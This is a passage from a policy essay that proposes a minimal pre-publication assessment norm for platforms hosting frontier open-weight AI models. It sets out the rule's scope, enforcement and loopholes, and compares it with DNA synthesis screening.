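| GitHub | One dominant site | Whether an attack is using its servers | GitHub, after consultation | Users, who wanted a narrower rule |
| Civitai | One site, few card processors | Whether a model imitates a real person | Payment companies | Payment companies |
| Hosts of frontier weights | Two main platforms | No check of capability | None agreed | Nobody yet |

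Model platforms are at least as concentrated as the DNA synthesis industry was, but they lack a simple check and someone with both the power and the wish to demand one. The check is easier to supply, because a platform can ask the developer for an assessment, much as a preprint server asks for proof of peer review.

### A minimal norm for new frontier weights

The smallest useful rule would add one step before a platform publishes a new frontier model.

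| Clause | Minimal norm for a platform |
|---|---|
| Scope | New weights that match the best open-weight model of a fixed date in hacking or biology, including heavily retrained versions |
| Test | The developer has published an assessment that answers a standard list of questions |
| Decision-maker | The developer judges the danger; the platform's staff check that the answers are complete |
| Conditions | The assessment covers a worst-case test, its results and who ran it, and modified copies link to it |
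| Timing | Before the weights become public, with a reply from the platform within five working days |
| Enforcement | No public download, search listing or free computing until the assessment is complete |

Staff would handle a few models a month and could ignore the other uploads. They would not have to guess a developer's purpose or run any tests. Finding qualifying models should also be fairly easy, because developers advertise high scores to attract users. Under the rule, Hugging Face would extend its existing documentation requirement to a few models before their first download.

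OpenAI's gpt-oss would have passed almost immediately, since the company published its worst-case study with the weights. Z.ai would have had to add safety results to GLM-5.3's model card, which had none. Moonshot would have had to try to restore the hacking skills it had removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro and report how far it got. These are modest demands on companies that can afford to train such models, and the results would give defenders and other developers information they now lack.

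But under this norm, a developer could report in a complete assessment that its weights would help a novice make a biological weapon and still publish them. The platform should therefore also refuse any model that crosses a red line the developer has adopted. The platform would not need its own threshold, because it would be enforcing the developer's promise. This provision would not cover developers without a red line, and it would give the others a reason to set theirs high.

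A developer could also exaggerate how thoroughly it had tested for dangers. Platform staff could not detect this by reading the document, just as DNA companies did not notice the disguised orders. If the platform sent one or two randomly chosen assessments a year to an outside evaluator, exaggeration would be riskier and the platform would not have to run tests itself.

The norm would be less effective against copies with their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker quotes George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, calling such models "certainly problematic". If each copy linked to the original model's worst-case results, users and staff could at least see which of the thousands of modified copies came from a dangerous model, and the platform could restrict access to those first. Uploaders could avoid this by hiding a copy's origin, and anyone could still distribute copies through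 file sharing.

None of this gives a platform a reason to adopt the norm first. If Hugging Face adopted it alone, a developer in a hurry could launch on ModelScope, and Hugging Face would lose visitors without delaying the release. The two platforms could adopt it on the same date, but Alibaba, which owns ModelScope, also publishes models, so it would be accepting a check on its own releases.

Funders and large customers could provide the missing pressure. The 2024 rule on DNA worked through the government's research funding, and governments could similarly tell the projects they fund not to use a platform that publishes frontier weights without an assessment. Banks and other large customers could refuse to buy such a platform's services. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face needs regulators' approval, which may offer another way to apply pressure. Regulators could ask for a commitment to treat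 all developers' safety assessments alike, which would fit their usual concern with competition, but their authority to demand the assessments themselves is less clear.
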